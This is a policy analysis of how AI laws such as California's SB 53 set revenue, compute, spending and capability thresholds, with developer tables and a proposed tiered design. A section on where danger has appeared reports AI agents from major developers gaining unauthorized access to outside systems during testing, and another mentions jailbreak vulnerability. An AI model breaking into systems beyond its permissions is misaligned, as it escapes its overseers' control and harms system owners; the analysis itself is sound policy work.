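| California SB 53 | Over $500 million in revenue, if over 10^26 operations | Preceding calendar year | Revenue of developer and affiliates | Basic report, incident reports, staff protections | Framework, risk summaries | The Legislature |
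| New York RAISE Act, first version | Over $100 million in compute costs for frontier models | Cumulative | Developer's spending on compute | None | Safety protocol, incident reports | The Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Same as SB 53 | Preceding calendar year | Revenue of developer and affiliates | Basic report, incident reports | Framework, risk summaries, filing, share of costs | The Legislature |
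| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Preceding calendar year | Revenue of developer and affiliates | Basic report, incident reports, staff protections | Framework, risk summaries, filing, share of costs, yearly audit | The Legislature |
| South Korea, local representative | Any one of two revenue thresholds and one on users | Preceding year, or its last three months for users | Company's revenue or Korean users | No representative | Appoint a representative | The government, by decree |
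| South Korea, safety duties | At least 10^26 operations | The system's training | The system's compute | None of these duties | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | The government, by decree |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or designation | The model's training | The model's compute, or Annex XIII criteria | Documentation, copyright policy | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The Commission |

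Suppose an independent lab with $30 million in revenue spends $200 million training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and offers it worldwide. The lab would be in the basic tier in all three American states, although the first version of New York's law would have made it a large developer. It could have safety duties in South Korea, and the EU would presume that its model poses systemic risk.

Suppose a second lab distills an equally capable model with 2 × 10^24 operations. The lab would have no duties under the three state laws, even if their revenue threshold were zero, because the model is below their compute threshold. Of the laws in the table, only the EU's lets an authority apply the strictest duties to this lab by naming its model.

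## Which AI developers a revenue threshold leaves out

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had well over $500 million in revenue in 2025, so the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 does not exempt any of them in 2026. It exempts Mistral, a French developer, and probably some laboratories that have raised billions of dollars but sell little. The Chinese developers in the table below trained their 2025 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law's compute threshold, so SB 53 would have excluded them whatever their revenue.

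"Unknown" in the table means unconfirmed. It does not mean zero, and the company may have published the figure.

| Developer | Revenue in 2025 | Money raised or spent | Training compute (operations) | Publishes weights | Tier in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion | $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025 | Over 10^26 | Some smaller models | Upper |
| Anthropic | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 | Unknown | No | Upper, if over 10^26 |
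| Google | Hundreds of billions of dollars (Alphabet) | Unknown | Unknown | Smaller models | Upper, if over 10^26 |
| xAI | $18.7 billion (SpaceX, including xAI) | About $12.7 billion of capital spending on AI in 2025 | Over 10^26 | Older models | Upper |
| Mistral | Unknown, but below $500 million | €3 billion raised in September 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Basic at most |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Below 10^26 in October 2025 | Yes | None, for its 2025 models |
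| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | About 3 × 10^24 (Kimi K2, 2025) | Yes | None, for its 2025 model |
| Zhipu | Unknown (about $43 million in 2024) | Unknown | About 4 × 10^24 (GLM-4.5, 2025) | Yes | None, for its 2025 model |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown, probably little or none | About $3 billion raised by April 2025 | Unknown | No | Probably basic at most |
| Thinking Machines | Unknown | $2 billion raised in July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

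The figures for OpenAI come from leaked accounts that Jacobs describes in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses* reports that the Financial Times verified the documents. The figures for Anthropic's revenue come from the prospectus for its planned share sale, as summarized in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and those for its spending come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

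xAI merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, at the start of 2026. Rockets and satellite internet brought in most of the combined revenue, but the AI segment earned 17 percent of it, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Inside SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That is about $3.2 billion, so the segment would pass the revenue threshold by itself. It also took 61 percent of the group's capital spending, which The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* puts at $20.74 billion.

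Mistral's 2025 revenue has to be estimated from its run rate, which was just over $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. If the run rate rose by the same amount each month, the company earned about $210 million over those twelve months. Mistral was aiming for $1 billion a year by the end of 2026. If it grows steadily to that level, it will earn well over $500 million in 2026 and pass the revenue threshold in January 2027.

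Training compute is harder to establish. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had exceeded 10^26 operations. Other major developers were expected to follow soon. Anthropic could afford a training run of this size, which cost at least $100 million in 2024. It spent more than seventy times that minimum on compute and infrastructure in 2025.

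For models whose developers publish the details, a standard estimate is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens

Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token (a short piece of text) and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 also uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 23 trillion tokens, which gives about 4.4 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning adds to these totals, but it would have to multiply them more than twentyfold to reach the compute threshold. Both companies have since released newer models, which may have used much more compute.

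None of the six developers in the lower part of the table is known to have passed 10^26 operations. The revenue threshold may therefore move very few developers, or none, from the upper tier to the basic one in 2026. That could change quickly, because a training run of this size costs much less than several of these developers have raised.

### Laboratories with no product

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until it had built one. If it keeps to this plan, it could train several models above the compute threshold before it sells anything. It would stay in the basic tier throughout, because money from investors doesn't count as revenue.

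Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025, is a less extreme case. It raised $2 billion before it had a product, and in October 2025 it began offering a service for fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models. Inflection AI, which mattered to Microsoft mainly for its staff and technology, also had little revenue for its importance.

Anthropic's accounts show that an AI developer can spend far more than it earns. In 2023 it had $41 million in revenue and an operating loss of $551 million, so its operating costs were $592 million. In 2024 its revenue was $386 million and its costs were about $3.4 billion, almost nine times as much. A $500 million revenue threshold would have left Anthropic out in both years, even though it would have met a spending threshold of the same amount.

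Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), describes the same pattern in much smaller companies. He says in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that a typical AI startup might be seven people, most of them with doctorates in computer science, and that some he has seen spent $100 million on training within their first 12 months. He offers this as a reason to regulate startups lightly, but it also means that a company with almost no customers can train at the scale that worries legislators.

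A laboratory without customers can't cause harm through sales, one of the main routes to harm. It can still use a model for its own research, lose control of it during a test, or have the model's weights stolen. In the basic tier, it doesn't have to tell the state about risks from internal use, even though all its use may be internal.

### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer can have many users and little revenue. Zhipu, for example, reported revenue of 312 million yuan, or about $43 million, for 2024. Other companies can run its models on their own computers, charge for access, and keep the income. A revenue threshold therefore counts only the use that the developer charges for.

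Some developers that publish model weights have high revenue. Google and OpenAI, for example, publish some smaller models and are far above $500 million. A revenue threshold can miss independent developers that publish weights, especially those with another source of money. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same controlling owner. Because affiliates' revenue counts, the fund's income could put DeepSeek in the upper tier even if its models earned nothing. DeepSeek belongs in that tier, but a hedge fund's fees are a poor reason to put it there because they have no connection with what a language model can do.

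The compute threshold, rather than the revenue threshold, currently excludes DeepSeek. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that its models were below 10^26 operations in October 2025, although testing by the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) than similar American models. A model that is easy to jailbreak isn't necessarily capable of serious harm, but the finding means that a developer outside the law can have weaker safeguards than the developers it covers.

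Some models are even further below the compute threshold because their developers started from someone else's weights. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by fine-tuning Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on examples of reasoning from its own larger model. The final training step probably cost less than $1,000, according to *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025). Producing the examples probably cost millions of dollars, and all the research behind the two original models may have cost close to $1 billion, but a company with no revenue can afford the final step.

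### States, universities and charities

Revenue is a measure for businesses, so a revenue threshold can miss other kinds of organization. A government laboratory gets its budget from the legislature and may have no sales. It could train a very large model for military or intelligence use without earning any revenue. A California law couldn't do much about a foreign government's laboratory whatever threshold it used, but a national law or an international agreement that copied the revenue test would have the same gap.

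Universities could fall on either side of the threshold. A large one with a hospital may take in several billion dollars a year in fees and grants, so it would be in the upper tier as soon as it began training a frontier model. A small research institute that trained the same model would be in the basic tier, mostly because it has no hospital revenue.

In the United States, a charity normally records donations as revenue, but a company does not record money from shareholders that way. Suppose two laboratories each receive $600 million in 2026 to train the same kind of model, one from a donor and the other from a venture capital fund. If the law uses the revenue in the charity's accounts, the donation puts the charity in the upper tier in 2027, but the investment does not put the company there. If the donor gives nothing in 2027, the charity returns to the basic tier in 2028, when its model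 may be at its most capable.

For now, this gap matters little because few universities or charities can spend more than $100 million on training one model. But SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI. A researcher with free access to a large enough cluster could train such a model without revenue or investors.

### The preceding-year test

Anthropic's booked revenue shows how late the preceding-year test can move a fast-growing developer into the upper tier. If SB 53 had already been in force in 2024, the results would have been:

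| Year | Revenue that year | Operating costs that year | Revenue the test would use | Tier, if over 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.4 billion | $41 million (2023) | Basic |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.6 billion | $386 million (2024) | Basic |
| 2026 | $16.3 billion (first half) | $17.0 billion (first half) | $4.6 billion (2025) | Upper |

Anthropic would not have been in the upper tier at any time in 2025, although its revenue grew twelvefold that year and it spent more than $12 billion. If it had not yet begun a training run above 10^26 operations, it would have had no duties under the law.

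Its 2025 revenue probably passed $500 million by the end of April, eight months before the upper tier would have applied. The accounts show revenue of $1,163 million for the first half of the year, and Fortune (2026) gives $787 million for the second quarter, which leaves $376 million for the first. It needed another $124 million to reach $500 million, and it had already averaged $125 million a month in the first quarter, with sales rising.

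In Anthropic's case the delay might not have mattered much, because the company had published its own safety policy in 2023. It would matter more for a developer with no written safety policy, and such a developer could grow just as fast. Appenzeller mentions a company that reached a run rate of $500 million after selling its product for about 15 months, when it had only tens of employees. Suppose a similar company makes its first sales in January 2027 and its monthly revenue rises by the same amount each month. Its revenue would be about $217 million in 2027 and $617 million in 2028. It would enter the upper tier in January 2029, nine months after it reached the $500 million run rate and two years after it began selling.

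Near the threshold, a developer's tier may also depend on its accounting. Anthropic records the full price of sales made through cloud companies as revenue and treats their share as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). If a developer sells $600 million of access through a cloud company that keeps a quarter, its revenue is $600 million by the first method and $450 million by the second. SB 53 refers to gross revenue, which seems to favor the first method, but a developer could argue that the cloud company is the seller and that the developer's revenue is only what it receives. These sales can be a large part of a developer's revenue, and they make up nearly half of Anthropic's, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

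### The investors' case for revenue

Appenzeller and Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, have made the fullest case for revenue thresholds. They say legislators tell them that AI bills are aimed at the largest companies and should leave startups alone. If so, a good threshold separates large companies from small ones. They argue that training cost and compute fail to do this, and that revenue does it better.

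Appenzeller and Perault object to cost thresholds because it is hard to determine who spent what. Different developers may pay for different phases of a model's training. If one developer spends $40 million on the first phase and another spends $10 million fine-tuning the result, the second developer's model has cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether the first phase counts. The second developer may be unable to find out the first figure, because weights can be published without disclosing what the training cost. The cost of the final run also leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts, which Appenzeller and Perault say can account for as much as 90 percent of the true cost. A law that counted all of this spending could cover a startup because of money that others had spent.

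The same uncertainty affects compute, and SB 53 has not removed it. Its total counts the compute used for changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." Suppose a startup uses 10^23 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model that was trained with 2 × 10^26. On the usual reading, only the startup's own compute counts, so it is far below the threshold. One reader of a newsletter on the bill argued that the wording could also include the original training run, which would make the startup a frontier developer.

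Compute thresholds also become outdated. Appenzeller calls any fixed number "a time bomb," because the fastest AI chips went from about 4 trillion to about 4 quadrillion operations per second in ten years. At the higher speed, one chip would need almost 800 years to perform 10^26 operations. If chips improve by another factor of 1,000 in the next ten years, one chip could do it in under ten months. He concedes that inflation erodes a revenue threshold too, but it does so far more slowly. At 3 percent inflation a year, $500 million would lose about a quarter of its value in a decade.

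There are two arguments for using revenue as a threshold. First, a developer has to get people to use its product to earn a lot of money, so high revenue shows that its model is affecting the world outside the laboratory. Second, a company with large sales can pay for lawyers, auditors and compliance staff. Appenzeller says that most companies have such staff by the time they reach about $500 million in revenue, although some get there with only a group of engineers and a web page that takes credit cards.

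These people have a financial interest in the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and Appenzeller says he sits in their board meetings. The firm has backed Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and it invested again in Mistral when that company raised €3 billion, according to cash.ch's *Mistral sammelt 3 Milliarden Euro für KI-Expansion ein*. A revenue threshold therefore helps companies in which the firm owns shares. The arguments may still be right, but this interest is a reason to check them against the accounts.

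The argument about aging is sound. The argument about derived models is a fair criticism of thresholds based on cost, but it gives less support to SB 53, which keeps the compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold. A startup still has to work out whether it is above 10^26 operations, because the law's basic duties depend on that number.

Revenue tracks the use of paid services, and probably some of their misuse. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that between 5 and 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. But revenue doesn't track the use or misuse of free models. Appenzeller himself says that some Chinese open-weight models are very widely used, and he gives this as a reason why restricting American developers would achieve little.

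A company with little revenue may still be able to pay for compliance with its investors' money. Anthropic had less than $500 million in revenue in 2024 and still covered $3.4 billion in costs. If the upper tier's duties cost $2 million a year, a laboratory that had raised $100 million could pay for a year of compliance with 2 percent of that money. Staff time is a better reason to simplify the duties for very small teams, though it doesn't apply to a laboratory with $3 billion. In a company of seven researchers, one may have to stop research to write the safety framework, and a competitor may get ahead.

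Appenzeller and Perault also think $500 million may be too low. They suggest considering much higher figures, such as the $100 billion revenue threshold in a Texas proposal. Based on 2025 revenue, that threshold would cover only Google among the ten developers in the table. It would exempt OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so a legislature that wanted to regulate the most capable models could not use it.

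Appenzeller and Perault would prefer to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development, and they say such a law would need few exemptions for small companies. They recommend a revenue threshold as a way to limit the damage from laws they think are misguided. Someone who believes that training a model can itself be dangerous has no reason to adopt a threshold designed for that purpose.

### Chilson's objection

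Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, argues the opposite in *More on SB 53*, written while the bill was before the Legislature. He writes that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." If the danger comes from a model's size and power, he says, it doesn't depend on the developer's revenue.

He thinks the risks are small and that SB 53's burdens outweigh its benefits for companies of every size, so he is not asking California to regulate startups. He argues that the exemption contradicts the law's purpose, and he attributes it to the compromises needed to pass the law. He also admits there is a practical case for it, because an expensive law that applied to everyone could protect established companies from new competitors. He advises firms that rely on the exemption to expect it to shrink or disappear.

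His second objection is that the revenue threshold is overinclusive because it counts all of a company's sales. About 9,100 American companies had more than $500 million in sales in 2024, according to figures he cites from the NAICS Association, a business-data firm. Most of them, such as banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers, don't develop frontier models. If one of them decided to train such a model, it would immediately have the upper-tier duties, while a specialist AI company with revenue below the threshold would not.

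SB 53 regulates very few of these companies because hardly any have tried to train a model above the compute threshold. Chilson expects almost all of the others to license a developer's model and adapt it, with or without the law, because that is much cheaper than training one. The law therefore adds little burden for companies outside the AI industry. The count still shows that revenue alone does not indicate whether a company develops AI, so the law relies entirely on the compute threshold to identify the relevant companies.

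Chilson also warns that thresholds favor large buyers that can hand the regulated work to a smaller, exempt supplier. Suppose a bank with $20 billion in revenue pays an independent laboratory with $30 million in revenue to train a frontier model, and then licenses the model. The laboratory is the developer and has the basic duties, while the bank has none. Counting affiliates' revenue toward the threshold doesn't help, because the bank doesn't control the laboratory. Appenzeller similarly thinks large companies will be the ones to game compute thresholds, for example by having a foreign company train a model and then using the published weights.

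Appenzeller's doubts about size as a measure of danger also support Chilson. He says that a small model trained for one specialized task can be very good at it, and he sees no clear reason why a large general model would be more dangerous. If he is right, a compute threshold misses some dangerous models. But a revenue threshold would probably miss more of them, since small companies can afford to build small specialized models.

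### Where danger has appeared so far

The public record in 2026 mostly supports defenders of the revenue threshold. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security testing, as Nolan reports. The other intrusions by AI agents that became public that year involved OpenAI, Google and Meta. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer with little supervision. All four companies earn many times the $500 million threshold, so lowering it would not have brought any of them into scope.

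This pattern is unsurprising because training the most capable agents now takes billions of dollars, and most companies that can spend that much also have large sales. The systems that broke into other people's computers belonged to the companies Appenzeller most wanted to separate from startups. The incidents also count against his view, expressed soon after SB 53 became law, that models could work for only minutes or hours on very simple tasks and were nowhere near acting by themselves.

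But the lack of reports from small developers is weak evidence that their models are safe, because the record would probably look the same if some of them had similar problems. Large companies test their agents more, have more outsiders watching them, and have to describe serious risks to investors before selling shares to the public. A private laboratory with fifteen employees has none of these pressures, and SB 53 requires it to report an incident only in fairly extreme cases.

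Measurements of how quickly other developers catch up are a better guide to the next few years. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. If a leading company's agent first managed a certain kind of intrusion in July 2026, an open-weight model would be able to do the same between November 2026 and February 2027, based on these estimates. Under SB 53, a growing developer can take most of a year to enter the upper tier after its revenue passes $500 million, which is longer than either estimated gap.

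Large companies also publish weights, so a four-month gap for open-weight models doesn't mean that low-revenue developers are four months behind. A model that does well on a standard set of tasks may also be much worse at a long, messy intrusion into a real network. But an open-weight model could do more harm than a closed model of the same ability, even if it arrives later, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it after an incident.

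If developers catch up by using less compute, as DeepSeek did in 2025, dropping the revenue threshold would not cover them, because they would still be below the compute threshold.

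## Choosing thresholds for AI developers

A legislature that wants to cover dangerous developers with little revenue can set a threshold on research spending, training compute or what a model can do, or combine these measures with revenue. Four invented companies show how the choices differ:

| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly spending on AI research | Its own training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
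| Laboratory with rich investors and no product | None | $1.2 billion | 2 × 10^26 operations |
| Developer of free open-weight models | $40 million | $300 million | 5 × 10^25 operations |
| Startup that fine-tunes another firm's model | $5 million | $3 million | 10^23 operations, added to a model that took 2 × 10^26 |
| Retailer that trains nothing | $20 billion | None | None |

Suppose the laboratory's model is among the most capable in the world and the open-weight developer's model is a few months behind. The startup fine-tunes a copy of another firm's model on virology papers, and the retailer licenses a chatbot for its website. A legislature worried about catastrophic misuse would want to cover the laboratory and the open-weight developer, know about the startup, and exempt the retailer. A $500 million revenue threshold alone would cover only the retailer.

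### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text for a spending threshold covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The research has to aim at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least as well as a typical person.

This threshold covers the laboratory from the start of the first year in which it expects to spend more than $1 billion, because planned spending counts. It would probably have covered Anthropic in 2024, based on the company's costs that year, two years before SB 53's revenue test would have. It doesn't cover the retailer, even if the retailer develops expensive software to forecast demand, because that software does only one job.

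Legislators without technical training can also follow a company's spending more easily than changes in how models work. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a high spending threshold lets a regulator focus its few experts on those firms and spares startups. If the rules apply to firms rather than individual models, the regulator also doesn't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. It can require each firm to report regularly on new capabilities in any of its models.

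The main practical difficulty is deciding which spending counts. A company could record part of the cost of a training run as a cost of serving customers. A laboratory might use a public computing cluster for free, so the law would have to count donated compute at its market price. Tax authorities already deal with similar questions when they grant research tax credits.

A developer might also divide $1.8 billion of research between two companies that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. Courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners, labor law can treat several companies as one integrated enterprise, and banking law includes tests for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be especially obvious in AI because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier.

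The open-weight developer, with $300 million in spending, is not covered. A spending threshold identifies rich laboratories well, but it is a poor way to find dangerous models that are cheap to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach could miss dangerous models from firms behind the frontier. They suggest a separate law for those firms if only a few could build models that help with biological weapons, but they doubt that the number would stay small for long. Once more firms could build such models, restricting who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attacks that use these models.

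### Training compute

In 2024 many researchers thought training compute was the best available measure. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed stricter requirements for models trained with more compute, and *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on British AI policy, still called the idea promising in 2025. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, sets out the case in detail. No one can train a large model without compute, developers can estimate the amount beforehand, and outsiders can in principle check it afterward. Because very large runs are expensive, a compute threshold can also avoid covering small companies and universities.

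More compute reduces a model's errors quite predictably, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped once training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from how testers score the answers. If the jumps are real, a regulator can't know which skill the next large model will gain, which is a reason to test the largest models first.

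*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, defends using compute to choose which models to test and basing any restrictions on the results. Without such a filter, every startup would have to run expensive tests on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

Reasoning models have weakened this case. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better on many tasks when it spends more time on a question, and this extra compute is used after training. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing laws and codes, finds that they base duties only on training compute, not on the compute used to run a model. SB 53 does count reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that reasoning models use heavily, so it leaves out only the compute used to run a model after training.

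If the total included the compute used to answer users, it would mostly measure popularity, because answering a popular chatbot's users can take far more compute than training the chatbot. A limit on the compute used for each answer wouldn't work for open-weight models, because the user decides how long the model runs.

Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI give the best defense of training compute as a threshold measure, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a comment that expresses their own views, not the Institute's. They point out that when two models use the same compute to answer a question, the one with more training tends to do better. Training compute is therefore still a rough guide to which models are most capable, but it has become less useful for judging how much training makes a model dangerous.

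That amount also falls over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a skill that first required 10^26 operations requires about 6 × 10^24 after three years, or four doublings. Meanwhile, the compute used for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or at least 64-fold in three years. A fixed threshold therefore comes to include ordinary models and miss dangerous ones, and distillation makes it miss more of them.

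Regulators also have to trust the figures they receive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have not set up an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report. But a very large training run leaves invoices, electricity bills and many witnesses, so hiding one would be risky.

A threshold of 10^26 operations covers the laboratory, and lowering it to 10^25 adds the open-weight developer. If the law counts only a company's own compute, neither threshold covers the startup or the retailer. For these four companies, a threshold of 10^25 operations works better than one based on revenue or spending.

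### Capability

A capability threshold is the measure most directly related to the potential harm because it depends on what a model can do, regardless of how little its developer spent on training. It is the only measure that could cover the startup, whose virology training may have made the model more dangerous than the original. Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act defines frontier models by capability instead of a fixed amount of compute, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill would require developers to give the federal government access to these models for testing.

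A threshold based on dangerous capabilities requires someone to run the tests, and developers may have a financial reason not to. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 30 percent chance of passing a test for dangerous skill in biology. The test costs $200,000, and passing would bring duties that cost $2 million a year. Testing then has an expected first-year cost of $800,000, while not testing costs nothing. A careful developer would be more likely to test, and so more likely to come into scope, than a careless one with the same model.

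Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They want regulation to produce evidence on these questions, so they think it unwise for a law's application to depend on already having it. Dangerous properties may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

If a developer's duties depend on test results, it can avoid those duties by not testing. A legislature can prevent this by using something else, such as training compute, to decide which models must be tested, and using the results only to decide which further duties apply. Government testers can also examine open-weight models without the developer's help, because anyone can download them. Capability tests are therefore most practical for the free models that a revenue threshold misses. They are less practical for a laboratory's unreleased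 models, which outsiders can't examine, and for startups' fine-tuned models, which number in the thousands.

### California's advice and its law

Governor Newsom asked for expert advice on frontier AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June, neither supports nor opposes any bill. It classifies thresholds by whether they are based on the developer (such as its headcount or revenue), the cost of building a model, the model's properties, or the model's impact. Its general rule is that the threshold should fit the purpose of the law.

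They call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape" because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek showed, and because such thresholds may cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. They also advise against using training compute alone, though they accept it as an easy first filter. They find tests of risk and measures of impact more promising for safety policy, but note that experts disagree about which tests to trust and that developers of open models may not know how people use them.

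They also want policymakers to consider how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how hard the measure is to calculate, and whether outsiders can check it. As a warning, they cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. Researchers found little sign that companies were complying.

Arnold and Bernardo had commented on a draft of the report in April. They too preferred compute, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds, and they recommended pairing compute with capability tests. They wanted more emphasis on updating thresholds, which they consider perhaps the most important part of an AI law, because any fixed threshold will eventually cover the wrong models. They also suggested narrowing a law without changing its threshold, for example by adding tiers with lighter requirements or a process for exempting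 models that turn out to be harmless.

SB 53 departs from this advice because its upper tier depends on a developer-level threshold, its basic tier depends on compute alone, and neither tier tests for capability or impact. The departure is smaller than it looks, because Bommasani and colleagues say that a revenue threshold may be appropriate when the aim is to protect startups, which was one of SB 53's aims. Their objection about large companies in other industries also matters little here, because the compute condition excludes a company such as a retailer that doesn't train models. But their objection about small companies with risky models still applies.

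The law follows the advice more closely on revision. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the enacted text, the tests for the yearly review closely match the three considerations in the California report, though the Legislature doesn't have to act on the review's findings.

### Combining conditions

Adding a condition to a both-and trigger never brings in more developers, because they must still meet all the old conditions, and adding one to an either-or trigger never removes any, because those that already qualified still do. Suppose 20 developers pass a compute threshold, 8 pass a revenue threshold and 6 pass both. The both-and trigger covers 6 developers, and the either-or trigger covers 22 (20 + 8 − 6).

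Developers must meet both conditions to fall in SB 53's upper tier, so the revenue condition can only exclude developers. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of the House released in June 2026, would add a revenue condition to the basic tier too, set at more than $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The laboratory with no revenue, which has at least the basic duties under SB 53, would have none of the draft's duties for frontier developers. For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

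Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposes a wider trigger. It gives two example thresholds, annual revenue of about $100 million "or" annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion. The wording suggests that passing either would be enough. But Anthropic presented the figures only as examples it had discussed internally, and the proposal refers to a "combination of thresholds" that also includes computing power and test results. It doesn't say how these would be combined.

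A later version, Anthropic (2026), is clearer. It would cover a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train. The company has a commercial interest in where these thresholds fall, since they determine which competitors share its duties. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, defines its thresholds in much less detail than its plan to override state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

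The four companies show the effect of each combination:

| Trigger | Laboratory | Open-weight developer | Startup | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's upper tier: over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Either-or version: over 10^26 operations or over $500 million in revenue | In | Out | Out | In |
| Anthropic's 2026 trigger: over 10^25 operations, and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research | In | Out | Out | Out |
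| Over 10^25 operations | In | In | Out | Out |

If SB 53 said "or" instead of "and", it would cover the laboratory, but also the retailer and thousands of other large companies that train no models. Anthropic's mixed trigger avoids this because a company has to pass a technical threshold before its revenue or spending counts. If the conditions were instead grouped to cover any company that either passed both the compute and revenue thresholds or spent $1 billion on AI research, spending alone could make the law apply to a company that had never trained a large model.

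None of the triggers in the table covers the startup, and only the lowest compute threshold covers the open-weight developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, suggests "multiple sufficient thresholds," with one for general capability and others for dangerous capabilities in specific areas such as biology. Meeting any one of these would be enough, so they could cover both companies if somebody tested their models.

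### A combined design

These measures work best together, with each one doing the job it is good at. One possible design is:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Every developer that has used, or plans to use, more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model | Register, file the results of a short set of danger tests, report incidents and stolen weights |
| Upper | A basic-tier developer that also passes 10^26 operations, $1 billion a year in AI research spending or $500 million a year in revenue, and any developer the authority designates | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess risks from internal use, have an outside audit |

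The laboratory is in the upper tier because of both its compute and its spending. The open-weight developer is in the basic tier, but the authority could move it up because of its test results. The startup and the retailer have no duties, although the authority could designate the startup if its virology model proved dangerous.

**Basic duties.** Low compute thresholds include many harmless models, so the duties attached to them should be cheap. A training run of 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million in 2024, so one of 10^25 cost roughly $10 million. If the basic duties cost $50,000, they would add half a percent to that. SB 53's basic tier is cheap too, but it requires no safety tests and has no civil penalty. This design requires tests from everyone above the compute threshold, so a developer can't avoid the upper tier by choosing not to test. A developer of open-weight models should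 file its test results before it publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterward.

A developer falls in the upper tier if it crosses any one of the compute, spending or revenue thresholds, because each misses some developers that the others cover. The compute threshold covers a developer with one very large model. The spending threshold covers a laboratory that relies on many smaller runs or on better algorithms. The revenue threshold covers a company whose models many paying customers depend on, even if none of those models is especially large.

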